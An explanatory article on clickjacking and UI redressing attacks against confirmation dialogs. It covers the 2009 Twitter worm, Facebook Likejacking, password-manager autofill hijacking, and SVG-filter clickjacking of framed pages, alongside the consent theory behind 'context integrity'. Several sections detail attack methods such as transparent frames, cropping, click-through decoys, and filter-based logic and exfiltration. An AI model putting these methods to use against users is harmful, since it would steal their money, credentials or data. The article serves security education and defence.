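# Clickjacking, Tapjacking and UI Redressing Attacks on Confirmation Dialogs

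## How a click comes to count as consent

UI redressing attacks leave a real control unchanged but alter what the user sees around it, so that the user activates it without meaning to. Clickjacking is UI redressing that captures mouse clicks, most often on web pages, and tapjacking captures taps on a touchscreen.

The attacks matter because a click is often the only evidence of consent that software receives. A confirmation dialog is any screen element whose activation a program treats as permission for an action, such as the "Allow" button on a request for the webcam, the "Pay" button of a checkout form, or the prompt in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a person) asks whether it may delete a file. The program behind the dialog cannot check what the person saw or meant, so it proceeds when it receives a report that someone pressed the button.

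### Where a click goes

A screen usually shows content from several parties at once. One web page may hold a newspaper's article, another company's video and advertisements from a third source. Security researchers call each of these parties a principal, meaning a website or app that the system treats as separate from the others and possibly hostile to them.

All the principals draw on one display, and the user has one pointer, so the system needs a rule for deciding which of them receives a click. A draft specification from the web standards consortium W3C (2024) requires browsers to send a click to the topmost target under the pointer. Browsers paint a page in layers, later ones over earlier ones, and find the topmost target by searching from the front layer back. Fraser (2010), writing on a W3C mailing list, compared this search to painting in reverse. A procedure sketched in the same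 exchange starts with every element whose borders enclose the clicked point and keeps those in the highest layer. It breaks any remaining tie by choosing inner elements over the ones that contain them, and then later elements over earlier ones.

A draft under discussion in January 2006 would have sent the click to the most deeply nested document at that point, even if the outer page had drawn something over it. Many browsers did not behave that way, and Baron reported that the working group replaced the sentence with one about paint order. Neither wording required the target to be visible to the user, so an element can be the first to receive a click even if it adds nothing to what the user sees.

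The program that receives the click acts with whatever authority the user has there. It can post under the user's name, spend the user's money or switch on the user's camera. Browsers assume that clicks and keystrokes clearly indicate what the user wants, according to *Clickjacking*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides. A 2012 paper by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, also titled *Clickjacking*, points out that any system where mutually distrustful principals share a display is exposed in the same way, which includes Android phones, where one app may draw over another.

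### One click, step by step

In February 2009 Twitter users began posting the words "Don't Click", followed by a link. The link led to a page with a button also labelled "Don't Click". Anyone who pressed it while logged in to Twitter posted the same message from their account. Shiflett (2009) analysed the page in *Twitter Don't Click Exploit* on the day it spread. It is a good example because it has so few parts.

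The process starts when a user signs in to a site, perhaps days before the click. The site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to that site, so the user does not have to type a password for every page.

Next the user opened the attacker's page, which contained a frame, a region that displays another page, often from a different site. The browser requested Twitter's home page for the frame and attached the user's Twitter cookie, as browsers then did, so Twitter returned the home page of a logged-in user. The frame's address also prefilled the message box with the worm's text, through a feature Twitter itself used to start replies. A site can now tell browsers not to show its pages in other sites' frames.

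The attacker then positioned the frame so that Twitter's real "update" button lay exactly over a decoy, a plain button on the attacker's own page. The attacker used the z-index, which sets the stacking order of overlapping elements, to put the frame above the decoy. Opacity runs from one (solid) to zero (invisible), and the attacker set the frame's opacity to zero. The browser still loaded the frame, laid it out and kept it on top, but the decoy showed through.

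When the user tried to click "Don't Click", the browser delivered the click to the topmost element at that point, which was Twitter's update button. Twitter's page responded as it would to any click, by submitting the message along with the cookie. Twitter received a request from the right browser, through the right form, in a valid session. The message went out to the user's followers, and some of them opened the link.

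Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents code from one site from reading or manipulating another site's pages. The policy worked as designed throughout this attack, so the attacker's page could not read the user's Twitter messages or press the update button. The attack therefore needs a person, because the policy does not limit where a person may click. The University of Calgary's *Clickjacking (UI Redressing)* explains that a malicious page cannot click the link itself but can get the user to do so. The attacker does not have to read the target page, and needs to know only its address and where the button will appear on it.

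Clickjacking also defeats a common defence against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached. Sites guard against this by placing an unguessable value in their forms and rejecting any submission that lacks it. In a clickjacking attack, the form in the frame is the site's own, so it already contains the value. Grossman's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques* listed this bypass among the reasons to take clickjacking seriously.

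The arrangement is awkward to ban because it is not malicious in itself. WHATWG's *This Week in HTML 5* (2008) found its best example on the download page of NoScript, a Firefox security extension that protected users against clickjacking. NoScript's author had placed an invisible frame over the "Install Now" button on NoScript's own site. The frame contained the install button from Mozilla's official add-ons site. Firefox trusted Mozilla's site as a source of downloads but would have blocked an installation from NoScript's, so the user's click opened the installation dialog at once and skipped a warning. The purpose was convenience, but the method relied on Firefox's trust in a site that users did not know they were clicking on.

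### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the records.

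No part of that system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone else leads it to use its authority on their behalf.

Tyler Close applied the idea to clickjacking in October 2008, in Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*. A browser acts for the user, whose logins it holds, and for every website whose pages it displays. When it fetches a page for a frame, it automatically adds the user's cookies, even if a hostile site requested the page. Close calls this ambient authority, meaning power that every request gets from its surroundings without anyone having to invoke it. The clickjacker reaches a logged-in page by naming it in a frame, just as the Tymshare user reached the billing file by naming it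 to the compiler. Unlike the Tymshare user, the clickjacker also needs the victim to click, which the victim does in good faith.

Close concluded that transparent frames were a distraction, because an attacker could instead engage the user in a clicking game and then, just before a click, send the whole browser to the page with the dangerous button. Close thought it better to give such pages secret addresses, so that an attacker couldn't load them. Huang and colleagues argued that the root cause is that the attacker presents a sensitive control out of context, and proposed that the browser or operating system guarantee the context.

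The two diagnoses are compatible, but Close's remedy covers fewer cases. It suits a bank's transfer page, which other sites have no reason to display, but does little for a control designed to appear on other people's sites. Willison (2010), in *3rd June 2010*, made this point about Facebook's Like button, which worked only because any site could embed it. Willison could see no way for Facebook to keep that function and be safe from clickjacking. A webcam request is even harder to protect because any website may ask for the camera. There is no address to keep secret, so protection depends entirely on the user having seen the request. Later work therefore concentrated on what must be true of the screen, the pointer and the timing when a click arrives.

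### From a bug report to a worm

In 2002 Jesse Ruderman reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that a page could put another site's content in a frame and make its own additions look like part of it. The report, *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, is the first warning on record, though it is narrower than later accounts suggest. Ruderman noted that a click inside a framed Amazon page would use the visitor's Amazon login and might buy a book or send money to someone. One suggestion was that a partly covered frame should turn grey and ignore clicks.

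The developers replied that pages could already draw things over frames, and that many sites relied on this for menus that dropped down over advertisements. One of them argued that elements above a frame were the greater danger, since elements beneath a frame never receive mouse events. Clickjacking depends on that same fact, because the user sees the decoy beneath while the invisible frame on top receives the click. Nobody in the thread discussed a completely invisible frame on top, and Mozilla closed the report without making a change.

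Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman, two web security researchers, named the attack in 2008. In *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), a CGISecurity interview from that October, Grossman said they had found the technique about a year and a half earlier and had later heard that browser makers had known of it since 2002. They had planned to present it at a New York conference in September, but one of their examples turned out to exploit an unpatched flaw in an Adobe product. According to ITBusiness.ca, they held back most of the material at Adobe's request. The day after their curtailed talk, Zalewski (2008), who had been studying the problem with colleagues at Google, described it on a web standards mailing list under the broader name "UI redress".

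The secrecy lasted less than two weeks. On 7 October Aharonovsky (2008), in *Malicious camera spying using ClickJacking*, published a small browser game that gave a website access to the player's webcam and microphone. The technique relied mainly on mixing real moves in the game with hijacked clicks. To hijack a click, the game's content was moved behind an invisible frame, so the player's next click landed on a setting in Adobe's Flash Player, then a standard browser plug-in for video and games.

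Aharonovsky first suspected that the dialog in which Flash asks for camera access was vulnerable, but found that it disabled itself when a page tampered with its visibility. The game instead targeted the Settings Manager, a set of web pages where users controlled Flash's permissions, which had no such protection. Adobe soon blocked those pages from loading inside frames. But the dialog was less secure than Aharonovsky believed. InternetNews' *Update Flash to protect against Clickjacking* (2008) reported a notice in which Adobe acknowledged that clickjacking also affected the camera and microphone dialog and promised an update by the end of the month.

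Criminals and pranksters used the simpler versions. Twitter blocked the "Don't Click" worm within hours and reported no harm beyond the repeated posts. Another worm spread on Facebook over a holiday weekend at the end of May 2010. Links with titles such as "The Prom Dress That Got This Girl Suspended From School" led to a blank page that invited visitors to click to continue. An invisible frame covered the page, so a click anywhere recommended it to the visitor's friends. Cluley, in *Viral clickjacking 'Like' worm hits Facebook users*, put the number of people caught in the hundreds of thousands and repeated a colleague's name for the trick, Likejacking.

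Two years later, Huang and colleagues still knew of only two kinds of clickjacking that had spread widely, the ones on Twitter and Facebook. Researchers had demonstrated much worse attacks, including the theft of private files and forged votes in online polls, but nobody knew how often attackers had used those techniques on real victims. Grossman had guessed in the 2008 interview that advertising fraudsters were already using clickjacking, but admitted to not knowing. Victims' reports would help little, because most victims would never notice the attack and the rest would struggle to describe it.

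### Why attackers aim at confirmation dialogs

Confirmation dialogs offer an attacker far more than a stolen Like, which is a nuisance the user can delete, and they take no more effort to exploit. Robert Graham, who ran the security firm Errata Security, said in Dark Reading's *Details of Clickjacking Attack Revealed With Online Spying Demo* that clickjacking defeats anything that relies on an "OK" box. Such a box reduces a decision to a single button press, in a place the attacker can usually work out beforehand. An attacker can get that press with a game or a link marked "skip this ad", whereas tricking someone into filling in a transfer form takes many steps, any of which may arouse suspicion.

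The effects can also outlast the click. The OAuth protocol lets a user give one service access to data held by another, such as photos or contacts, without sharing a password. Once the user presses a button on an approval page, the first service can keep fetching the data by itself. Huang and colleagues cite an attack that captured the click on that button, and Yibelo, in *DoubleClickjacking*, has since demonstrated takeovers of Salesforce and Slack accounts. Changing a password may not help the victim, because the attacker never had it and instead holds a permission recorded as granted by the user.

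Requiring a second click to confirm the first is a weak remedy. Facebook began asking users to confirm Likes from suspect sites, but Huang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can prompt a double-click may get the user to click both the Like button and the confirmation. Zalewski considered a stronger check, making people retype a password or solve a puzzle before any action open to abuse. Zalewski wrote that this would be tolerable for a few critical operations but very impractical every time someone adds a friend or deletes a single email.

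## What a user must see for a click to be a real confirmation

A click is good evidence of agreement only if the user sees the true screen and has enough time to understand it before clicking. Huang and colleagues named this condition context integrity. They divide the context of an action into what the user should see just before acting and when the user acts, and they break context integrity into three narrower conditions.

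### The three conditions

Target display integrity requires the sensitive control to be fully visible, and this has to include everything that tells the user what the control will do. Suppose a payment form has been on the screen for a minute and the user's real cursor is on its "Pay" button, but an attacker's box covers the recipient and the amount. Target display integrity is the only condition that fails here, and it fails even though the button itself is fully visible.

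Pointer integrity requires the visible cursor or touch feedback to show where the input will land. Suppose a webcam dialog stays uncovered in a corner of a page, but the page hides the real cursor and draws a false one some distance away. When the user moves the false cursor to a "skip this ad" link and clicks, the real click lands on "Allow". A page can similarly misdirect keyboard input by switching the focus to another field while the user types. On a touchscreen the finger does the pointing, so *Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He et al., 2014) treats pointer integrity as unnecessary there.

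Temporal integrity requires the control to have been in place long enough for the user to take it in. Suppose the user reaches for a "claim your free iPad" button and the page puts a payment button in its place just before the press. The payment button is fully visible when the click arrives, and the cursor is genuine, but the user decided to click before the button was there. People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on a screen. Huang and colleagues observe that this is a race condition affecting a person, similar to the software fault in which a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it.

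Huang and colleagues define the requirement in two ways. Sometimes they say that the control must be fully visible, which describes the screen, and sometimes that users must be able to see and recognise it, which also depends on the user. Software can check whether a control was visible but can only infer whether the user recognised it, so their proposed defence compares images of the screen and measures elapsed time. Most of the later criticism concerns what those checks leave out.

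Someone also has to decide what the "true screen" is. Huang and colleagues leave this to the website, which marks its own sensitive controls. Fred Andrews objected on a W3C mailing list that users may have their own views about which elements are sensitive, and that browser extensions may alter a page for good reasons, such as adding a warning. Huang (2012) asked in reply whether PayPal should accept payment clicks without noticing that an extension had changed its checkout dialog. They were thinking of different cases, and neither persuaded the other. The website's version of the screen is a good standard when another website has tampered with it, but a poor one when the user chose the changes.

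### From a click to an agreement

A program that treats a click on "Allow" as agreement depends on several premises, and an attack needs to remove only one of them.

| Premise | What removes it |
|---|---|
| A person made the click. | Software generated it. |
| The whole dialog was in view. | Something hid or covered part of it, so target display integrity failed. |
| The person was aiming at "Allow". | The visible cursor was false, so pointer integrity failed. |
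| The person had time to take the dialog in before deciding to press. | The dialog appeared or moved just before the click, so temporal integrity failed. |
| The person did take it in, as a request for permission to do this particular thing. | Distraction, habit or training got in the way. |
| The dialog described the action truthfully. | Its text was false or left out something important. |
| The person was competent and free to refuse. | Someone applied a threat, or the person lacked the capacity to decide. |

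If all of these premises hold, we can reasonably conclude that the person agreed. Context integrity covers only those about view, aim and time.

A person who clicks without seeing what they are confirming may not object to the result. After one of their experiments, Huang and colleagues asked participants who had not noticed a Like button whether they would approve of the resulting post, and they left those who said yes out of one of their counts of victims. Such people may be content with the outcome, but they did not agree to it, because they did not know they were being asked. A click obtained this way is therefore not evidence of either agreement or refusal.

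### Persuasion, imitation, synthetic clicks and false descriptions

An attacker can persuade users to make an unwanted click without altering the dialog. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an attacker surrounds a genuine Like button with pictures from a charity's website. Visitors press the button intentionally because they think they are endorsing the charity's work.

Huang and colleagues exclude this kind of social engineering from their threat model because it can succeed even when the system is perfectly designed and built. They see context integrity as a form of isolation between applications, like the rule that one program may not write to another's memory. A browser can enforce isolation because it has a record of what each site drew and where, but it has no similar way to detect a misleading photograph. The exclusion also gave them a realistic target for their experiments, where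 they counted a defence as successful if it made an attack no more effective than persuasion alone.

*User Interface Security and the Visibility API* (Kaminsky, Huang and Maone, 2016), a draft web standard, states that its protections do nothing against misleading content placed around a dialog so that it seems to be part of it. The user may end up with the same false belief whether an attacker covers the amount on a payment form or prints a false amount right beside the form, but only covering the amount violates target display integrity.

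Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance for developers of the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, points out that a fake permission prompt drawn by an attacker cannot do much harm, because pressing its button grants nothing. Covering the site's name in a real prompt with another name is much more dangerous, because the browser then grants a real permission to a site the user has misidentified.

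Synthetic clicks are input events that software generates without a physical click, so there is no user to deceive. Blocking them does not stop UI redressing, because verifying that a person clicked does not establish what that person saw. *Using Context to Verify Human Intent* (Shuang, 2020) found that attacks using a false interface to deceive the user defeated every existing defence against malware that impersonates the user at the operating-system level.

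A dialog can also be fully visible but false. Suppose a prompt reads "Allow this site to test your connection", but the button turns on the camera. All three conditions of context integrity hold. Comparing the dialog on the screen with a clean copy reveals no difference, because both contain the false sentence. Chromium tries to prevent such cases by controlling who writes the text. People often propose letting websites explain inside a permission prompt why they want the permission, but Chromium avoids this because an attacker could use the explanation to talk users into granting it.

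### Trained players, hidden lines and habit

Huang and colleagues tested a button that was visible but whose meaning a game had taught players to ignore. Players clicked a series of buttons as fast as they could, many marked with smiley faces or words such as "great" and "awesome". A Like button then appeared as the next target, with no overlay or false cursor, and 83 of 84 players clicked it.

The logs showed many players moving the mouse around the Like button for several seconds before they pressed it. A short delay would have changed nothing for them, so the fact that they were in a hurry is weak evidence that temporal integrity failed. Huang and colleagues treat these as knowing clicks that no clickjacking defence should be expected to stop. They suggest that the players wanted to finish the game, did not mind the result or perhaps did not understand the consequences. These explanations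 matter for consent, because a player who did not mind the result arguably agreed to it. The follow-up survey could not reliably distinguish such players from those who took the button for a game piece and so had not agreed, because some participants gave answers that contradicted the logs.

The second hard case is a dialog that looks harmless at the top and has a working "Allow" button, but mentions sharing the user's contacts only in a line further down, which the user must scroll to see. A strict reading of "fully visible" rules this out, but comparing the dialog with a clean copy might reveal nothing wrong, because the clean copy would also open at the top. This is UI redressing if a hostile page shrank the frame until the line was out of view, but bad or dishonest design if the dialog's own designer put the line there, even though the user sees the same thing in both cases.

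American contract law deals with a related problem when a website links to its terms and treats a later click as acceptance. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a customer had gone through four web pages to buy a subscription. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered separately whether the pages gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the customer unambiguously assented to them, and it ruled for the customer. *That's a Wrap*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the notice was in small grey type outside the natural path through the sign-up, and that its wording did not match the button. The test leaves room for disagreement. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, describes a later decision that found assent on a similar ClassPass screen, partly because of the screen's heading. Context integrity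 does not require conspicuousness, so grey type that nobody reads would satisfy it.

Habitual clicks are an even harder case, because nothing on the screen is wrong. A user sees the whole dialog, has a genuine cursor and plenty of time, and presses "Allow" because they always do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a comparable case, in which a patient could understand a simple explanation if she tried, but through her own neglect doesn't. On one view, which the entry traces to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, having the opportunity to choose well is often what matters. The habitual click would then count as consent.

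That conclusion is weaker if the party asking knows that people do not read the dialog. Millum and Bromwich argue in *Informed Consent* that researchers risk invalidating consent when they keep using explanations they know people do not understand, even though better ones are available. The same reasoning applies to a company that knows from its own data that almost everyone dismisses a prompt within a second. Even if an individual user was careless, the company chose to rely on that carelessness.

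### Is an intact display necessary or sufficient for consent?

What a user must see depends partly on what consent means. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes autonomous authorization, in which a person knowingly and freely permits something, from effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules. A software maker can decide that any click on a fully visible button counts as effective consent, but whether the click is also an autonomous authorization depends on whether the user understood what they were permitting and chose it freely.

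The best argument that an intact display is necessary comes from cases where people misunderstand the question. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that valid consent requires people to understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. In their later article, a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient mishears this as a question about traffic and says yes, which is not consent of any kind. A user who presses an invisible "Allow" button while trying to skip an advertisement is in the same position, because they are responding to something other than the permission request.

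People can consent to a request without seeing it. A blind person can hear it through a screen reader, which speaks the contents of a page aloud, and agree to it. Kaminsky and colleagues recognise that whole classes of attack may be impossible on such software, and they instruct it to report full visibility where visibility does not apply. A sighted user might also already know what a covered line says. A real confirmation requires the user to know what the request says, usually but not necessarily from an intact display.

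The argument that an honest, readable dialog is enough depends on how little a person must understand to consent. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 64 percent did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. They argue that these patients' consent may still be valid, because a person can consent to an act without understanding all its risks. By that standard, a user who sees an honest dialog asking for the camera, and knows that "Allow" switches the camera on, has understood enough. It seems unreasonable to demand more of the software if the user had a fair chance to read the dialog.

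Akhawe and colleagues tested this optimistic view with games that kept a Like button fully visible for at least a second before the click. In one game, the player rests the mouse in the bottom left corner, watches blocks fall in the top right corner and clicks when a block reaches a hole. During a pause, while the player is still watching the top right corner, the page replaces the clicking area with a Like button. After the researchers removed repeat participants and those who admitted clicking knowingly, 55 percent of the remaining 86 players clicked the button.

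Another game trains players to click an asteroid, move the mouse a fixed distance and click again. With practice the brain issues these movements as a single command, which is hard to cancel halfway. The Like button is where the second click will land, and 20 percent of players pressed it. Akhawe and colleagues conclude that the conditions of context integrity are necessary for a secure interface but not sufficient, because a person must also pay attention to the control, perceive it correctly and act after perceiving it. Their five attacks had success rates from 20 to 99 percent. The participants were paid to play games and the target was a small button inside a hostile page, so these figures may not apply to a large dialog in its own window. The researchers expected the borders of a pop-up window to reduce the success rate.

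A further objection is that even a user who pays perfect attention may not give valid consent if the company behind the dialog hides a relevant fact. Millum and Bromwich describe two drug trials in which the researcher tells a volunteer about risks A and B and mentions that there may be unknown ones. In one trial nobody knows of any other risk, but in the other the researcher knows about risk C and keeps quiet. Both volunteers hear the same words and understand them equally well, yet only the volunteer in the honest trial gives valid consent, because the other researcher has controlled the decision by withholding risk C. Two dialogs could likewise look identical, and inspecting the screen would not reveal which one came from a company that was hiding something.

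Display integrity also leaves out much of what medical ethicists require. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* lists seven elements proposed by Beauchamp and Childress: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, recommendation, understanding, decision and authorization. An intact screen helps deliver a disclosure and connect the user's decision to the right action. It does not affect whether the user is competent or under threat.

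Strictly speaking, an intact display is neither necessary nor sufficient for consent. It matters more for whether a program may rely on a click. Millum and Bromwich separate whether consent is valid from whether the person who receives it may proceed. A doctor with no reason to suspect a misunderstanding may do nothing wrong by proceeding, even if the patient's consent is invalid. A doctor who does have reason to suspect one should stop. Developers who know that another site or app can cover their dialog likewise have reason to doubt the clicks they receive, unless they have some protection against it.

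## Hiding or partly covering a real dialog in a web page

When a page shows another site's dialog in a frame, the same-origin policy protects the dialog's contents, but the page can still make the frame transparent, put other elements in front of it or cut off its edges. Each of these breaks target display integrity.

### Hiding and cropping the control

The Twitter worm put a transparent frame in front of a visible decoy. Huang and colleagues describe a second method, which reverses the layers. The attacker covers the real dialog with an opaque decoy and gives the decoy a style setting that makes the browser skip it when finding the topmost target for a click. A click on the decoy therefore goes to the dialog behind it. The setting also has legitimate uses, such as letting people click links that lie under a decorative image.

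This makes the attack harder to detect. A browser could have caught the Twitter worm by checking whether the frame's opacity was zero, but a dialog behind a click-through decoy stays fully opaque, so inspecting the dialog alone reveals nothing wrong.

Cropping leaves only part of the real dialog visible. The attacker places the dialog inside an opening the size of its "Pay" button, then shifts it until only the button shows. The user sees the real button without the text that explains it, and so interprets it from whatever the attacker writes beside it. In an extreme version, the attacker makes many one-pixel openings onto the dialog and arranges the pixels into a picture. A click anywhere on the picture lands on the dialog.

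A service such as PayPal could move its "Pay" button to a random place each time the form loads, so that an attacker would not know where to direct the victim's click. Huang and colleagues considered this proposed defence unreliable, because an attacker can keep the victim clicking until one click lands on the button.

### The covered payment form

Hiding a dialog works on people who don't know it is there, while covering part of one also works on people who know they are making a payment and read the form before they press the button.

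Suppose a payment service lets shops embed its checkout form in a frame. A fraudster requests a payment of $400 and loads the form into a page that asks for a $4 donation to a food bank. The fraudster can open the same form beforehand to see where each line appears, then place two small opaque patches in front of the frame to change what the donor reads.

| Part of the form | What the payment service drew | What the donor sees |
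|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The fraudster's account | The food bank's name, on a patch |
| Amount | $400 | $4, on a patch |
| Button | "Pay" | The same "Pay" button, uncovered |

The donor reads the form, decides to give $4 and presses "Pay". No patch covers the button, so the browser delivers the click to the payment service's page, and the service sends $400 to the fraudster. Reading the form more carefully would not have helped, because the important lines were false.

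A defence that checks only whether something covers the button would miss this attack. A complete check must also include windows outside the page, because an attacker can cover part of a dialog with a separate pop-up window, as Huang and colleagues note.

The Twitter and Facebook worms both hid the whole button. Huang and colleagues described the covered payment form only as a possible attack and cited no victims.

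### A wallet confirmation in a hidden layer

Some confirmation dialogs belong to browser extensions. MetaMask, for example, stores the keys to a person's cryptocurrency and asks for approval before sending any. An extension's screens are web pages, so a hostile site can put them in a frame if the extension lets websites load them.

MetaMask announced in 2022 that it had fixed a flaw of this kind in its cryptocurrency wallet. The Brazilian news site CriptoFácil quotes the company's explanation that an attacker could run the wallet's browser extension as a hidden layer on top of another site. The flaw affected only the browser version and could have cost users their cryptocurrency. René Kroka and José Almeida of the United Global Whitehat Security Team discovered it. According to CriptoNoticias, MetaMask paid the group $120,000 and said that no users had been affected.

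This case resembles the Twitter worm, with a wallet in place of a message box. The simple remedy is for the wallet to block other sites from displaying its confirmation screen, since it has little reason to allow this. Extensions that need to place their controls inside other sites' pages are much harder to protect.

### Dialogs that extensions insert into a page

A password manager stores a person's logins, payment cards and addresses. When the person reaches a form, the manager's extension offers to fill it in, usually through a small menu beside the field. The extension treats a click on a menu entry as permission to copy the stored data into the page.

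Many extensions show this menu by adding it to the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal record of everything on the page. Scripts on the page can change the DOM, so they can make the extension's menu invisible while it still responds to clicks, according to *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks*, an October 2025 notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

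The attack needs no frame:

1. The attacker's page contains a form with fields for, say, a name and address.
2. The extension recognises the fields and adds its menu to the page.
3. The page makes the menu invisible and shows something ordinary in the same place, such as a cookie banner or a test for telling people from robots.
4. The user clicks to dismiss the banner, and the click lands on the menu.
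5. The extension fills in the form, and the page's script reads the fields.

The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the extension has put its menu inside the attacker's own page. Rules that stop other sites from framing a page do not prevent it either, because the attack does not use frames.

Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, presented the attack as "DOM-based extension clickjacking" at the DEF CON 33 conference in August 2025. Tóth had tested it on popular password managers, and USC Office of Cybersecurity's *Clickjacking password manager exploit* (2025) named 1Password, Bitwarden and LastPass among those affected. According to The Hacker News (2025), Tóth said that one click anywhere on an attacker's website could give away card details, personal data or logins, including the temporary codes many sites require in addition to a password. Tóth added that the technique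 would work against other types of extension.

How much a click released depended on the product and on the kind of data. 1Password published a breakdown for its own extension:

| Stored item | Could a hijacked click fill it in with no alert? | Where the data could go |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | No | Nowhere without a further confirmation |
| Personal details | Yes | Any website, including the attacker's |
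| Login or one-time code | Yes | Only a website that matches the saved item |
| Passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) | Yes | Only a website that matches the passkey |

Each click could release at most one item. A stolen one-time code expires after 30 seconds, and a hijacked passkey gives the attacker a signature that works once. Personal details were the most exposed, because people expect to fill in their address on sites they have never visited.

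Logins were safer, but less safe than they appear in the table. By default, 1Password offers a login saved for one part of a site on its other parts too, so a password saved for auth.example.com may also appear on support.example.com. An attacker who could run code on the support pages might collect the password without breaking into the login page. 1Password has a stricter setting that offers a login only at the exact address where the user saved it, but warns that this can make the extension much less convenient.

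Tóth's work showed that the attack was possible. The University of Southern California said in a notice on 27 August 2025 that there were no known real-world attacks, although millions of people could be at risk. 1Password had also received no reports of exploitation.

### Why 1Password added another dialog

1Password tried several technical defences, studied those of its competitors and concluded that "there is no comprehensive technical fix". Its menu shares the page's visual space, so an extension has to check for tampering in a place the attacker controls. The attacker can also use the same transparency and layering as legitimate sites. Some of the proposed defences worked only in certain browsers, and others broke legitimate websites.

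The company instead extended a protection it already had for payment cards. Before filling in a card, 1Password shows an alert drawn by the browser, which a page cannot hide or cover. Version 8.11.7.2, which the company sent to the browser stores in August 2025, lets users turn on similar alerts for other kinds of data.

The extra click is more useful here than it was for Facebook's Like button, because the user must press something that the page cannot disguise. But the new alerts are optional, and according to the advisory, anyone who has not turned them on is still affected. A person who installed the update without changing the settings could still give their personal details to a hostile page with one hijacked click.

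CERT/CC suggested that worried users consider limiting or turning off autofill. 1Password thinks most people would be less safe without it, because they would reuse weak passwords or paste good ones into fraudulent sites, whereas autofill offers a login only on a matching site. 1Password has an obvious interest in defending autofill, but its argument is sound for logins. The argument does not apply to personal details, which the extension will fill in on any site, so people who worry about clickjacking could sensibly keep autofill for passwords and restrict it for everything else.

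In October 2025, CERT/CC said password managers were still exposed to varying degrees while their makers worked on defences. It said no single party could remove the problem because websites, extension makers and users each control only part of it.

Autofill built into the browser can still be vulnerable to clickjacking, because developers have to correctly draw its dialogs where web pages cannot reach them. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109876 Insufficient UI Warning of Dangerous Operations in Mozilla products* records a flaw in Firefox versions 120 to 138 that let a malicious page use clickjacking to obtain saved payment cards.

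### Redrawing a framed page with filters

Ordinary clickjacking works poorly on dialogs that take several steps. If a dialog requires a click, a pause, a ticked checkbox and another click, an attacker who has hidden it cannot easily tell which step the user has reached, and so cannot use the decoy page to guide them. Security researcher Lyra Rebane found a way around this and described it in *SVG clickjacking* (2025), published on lyra.horse.

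The technique uses SVG filters, which blur, recolour or move the pixels of an image before the browser displays it. Rebane had been using them to imitate the glass effect in Apple's new interface and found that they also worked on frames from other sites. An attacker could therefore change how a framed page looked, down to individual pixels, while its buttons and text boxes still worked.

One filter combines two images by arithmetic. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and two images have brightness *a* and *b* at some point, the result there is

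*k₁ab + k₂a + k₃b + k₄*

The page's author chooses the four constants, and the browser treats any result above 1 as white and any result below 0 as black. Suppose *k₂* is 4 and the other constants are zero. Mid-grey text, with a brightness of 0.5, has a result of 2, so it turns white and disappears against a white background. Black text stays at 0 and remains visible.

Rebane used a filter to disguise a form for setting a new password. It removed the form's grey prompt and its red warning that the password was too short, but kept the black letters the user typed. An attacker could then present the text box as part of something else and ask the user to type a particular word, which would become their new password.

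The filters can also respond to what the framed page shows. A filter can copy a few pixels from the frame, spread their colour across a whole image and multiply the brightness by 100. The image turns black if those pixels were black and white otherwise, so the filter can test, for example, whether a dialog has opened. Filters can also combine the results of these tests, with black as 0 and white as 1. Multiplying two results gives 1 only if both are 1, which is a logical AND. Adding them gives OR, and subtracting a result from 1 gives NOT.

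In one demonstration, the target page requires the user to open a dialog, wait for it to load, tick a box and press a second button. The filter checks whether the dialog is open, whether it has loaded, whether the box is ticked and whether the final message has appeared, then displays one of five pictures. If the dialog has loaded and the box is empty, for example, the picture shows the user where to click to tick it. The user gets a sensible response at every stage and never sees the real dialog.

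Rebane used a longer version of the attack on Google Docs. The user pressed a real button labelled "Generate Document", typed a supposed anti-robot code into a real text box and then pressed more buttons. Meanwhile, the filters hid the text box's prompts and suggestions and covered the loading screen. Google paid Rebane $3,133.70 for the report.

The attacker's scripts cannot read the filtered image, so the same-origin policy still holds in that respect, but the user can see the image and might pass the information to the attacker. Rebane built a filter that draws a QR code and described how an attacker could use one to encode a web address containing text from a framed page. A user who scanned the code and opened the address would send the text to the attacker. This works only on pages that allow framing, which Rebane acknowledged is rare for pages that display secrets.

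### Whether browsers should have allowed it

Rebane reported the problem to Mozilla in *SVG filters can be applied to cross-origin iframes, enabling SVG clickjacking*. The first reply, much like the one Jesse Ruderman received in 2002, was that a page can already place anything over a frame, and that sites that object can forbid other sites to frame them. Rebane answered that placing elements over a frame does not let an attacker react to its contents or extract text from it.

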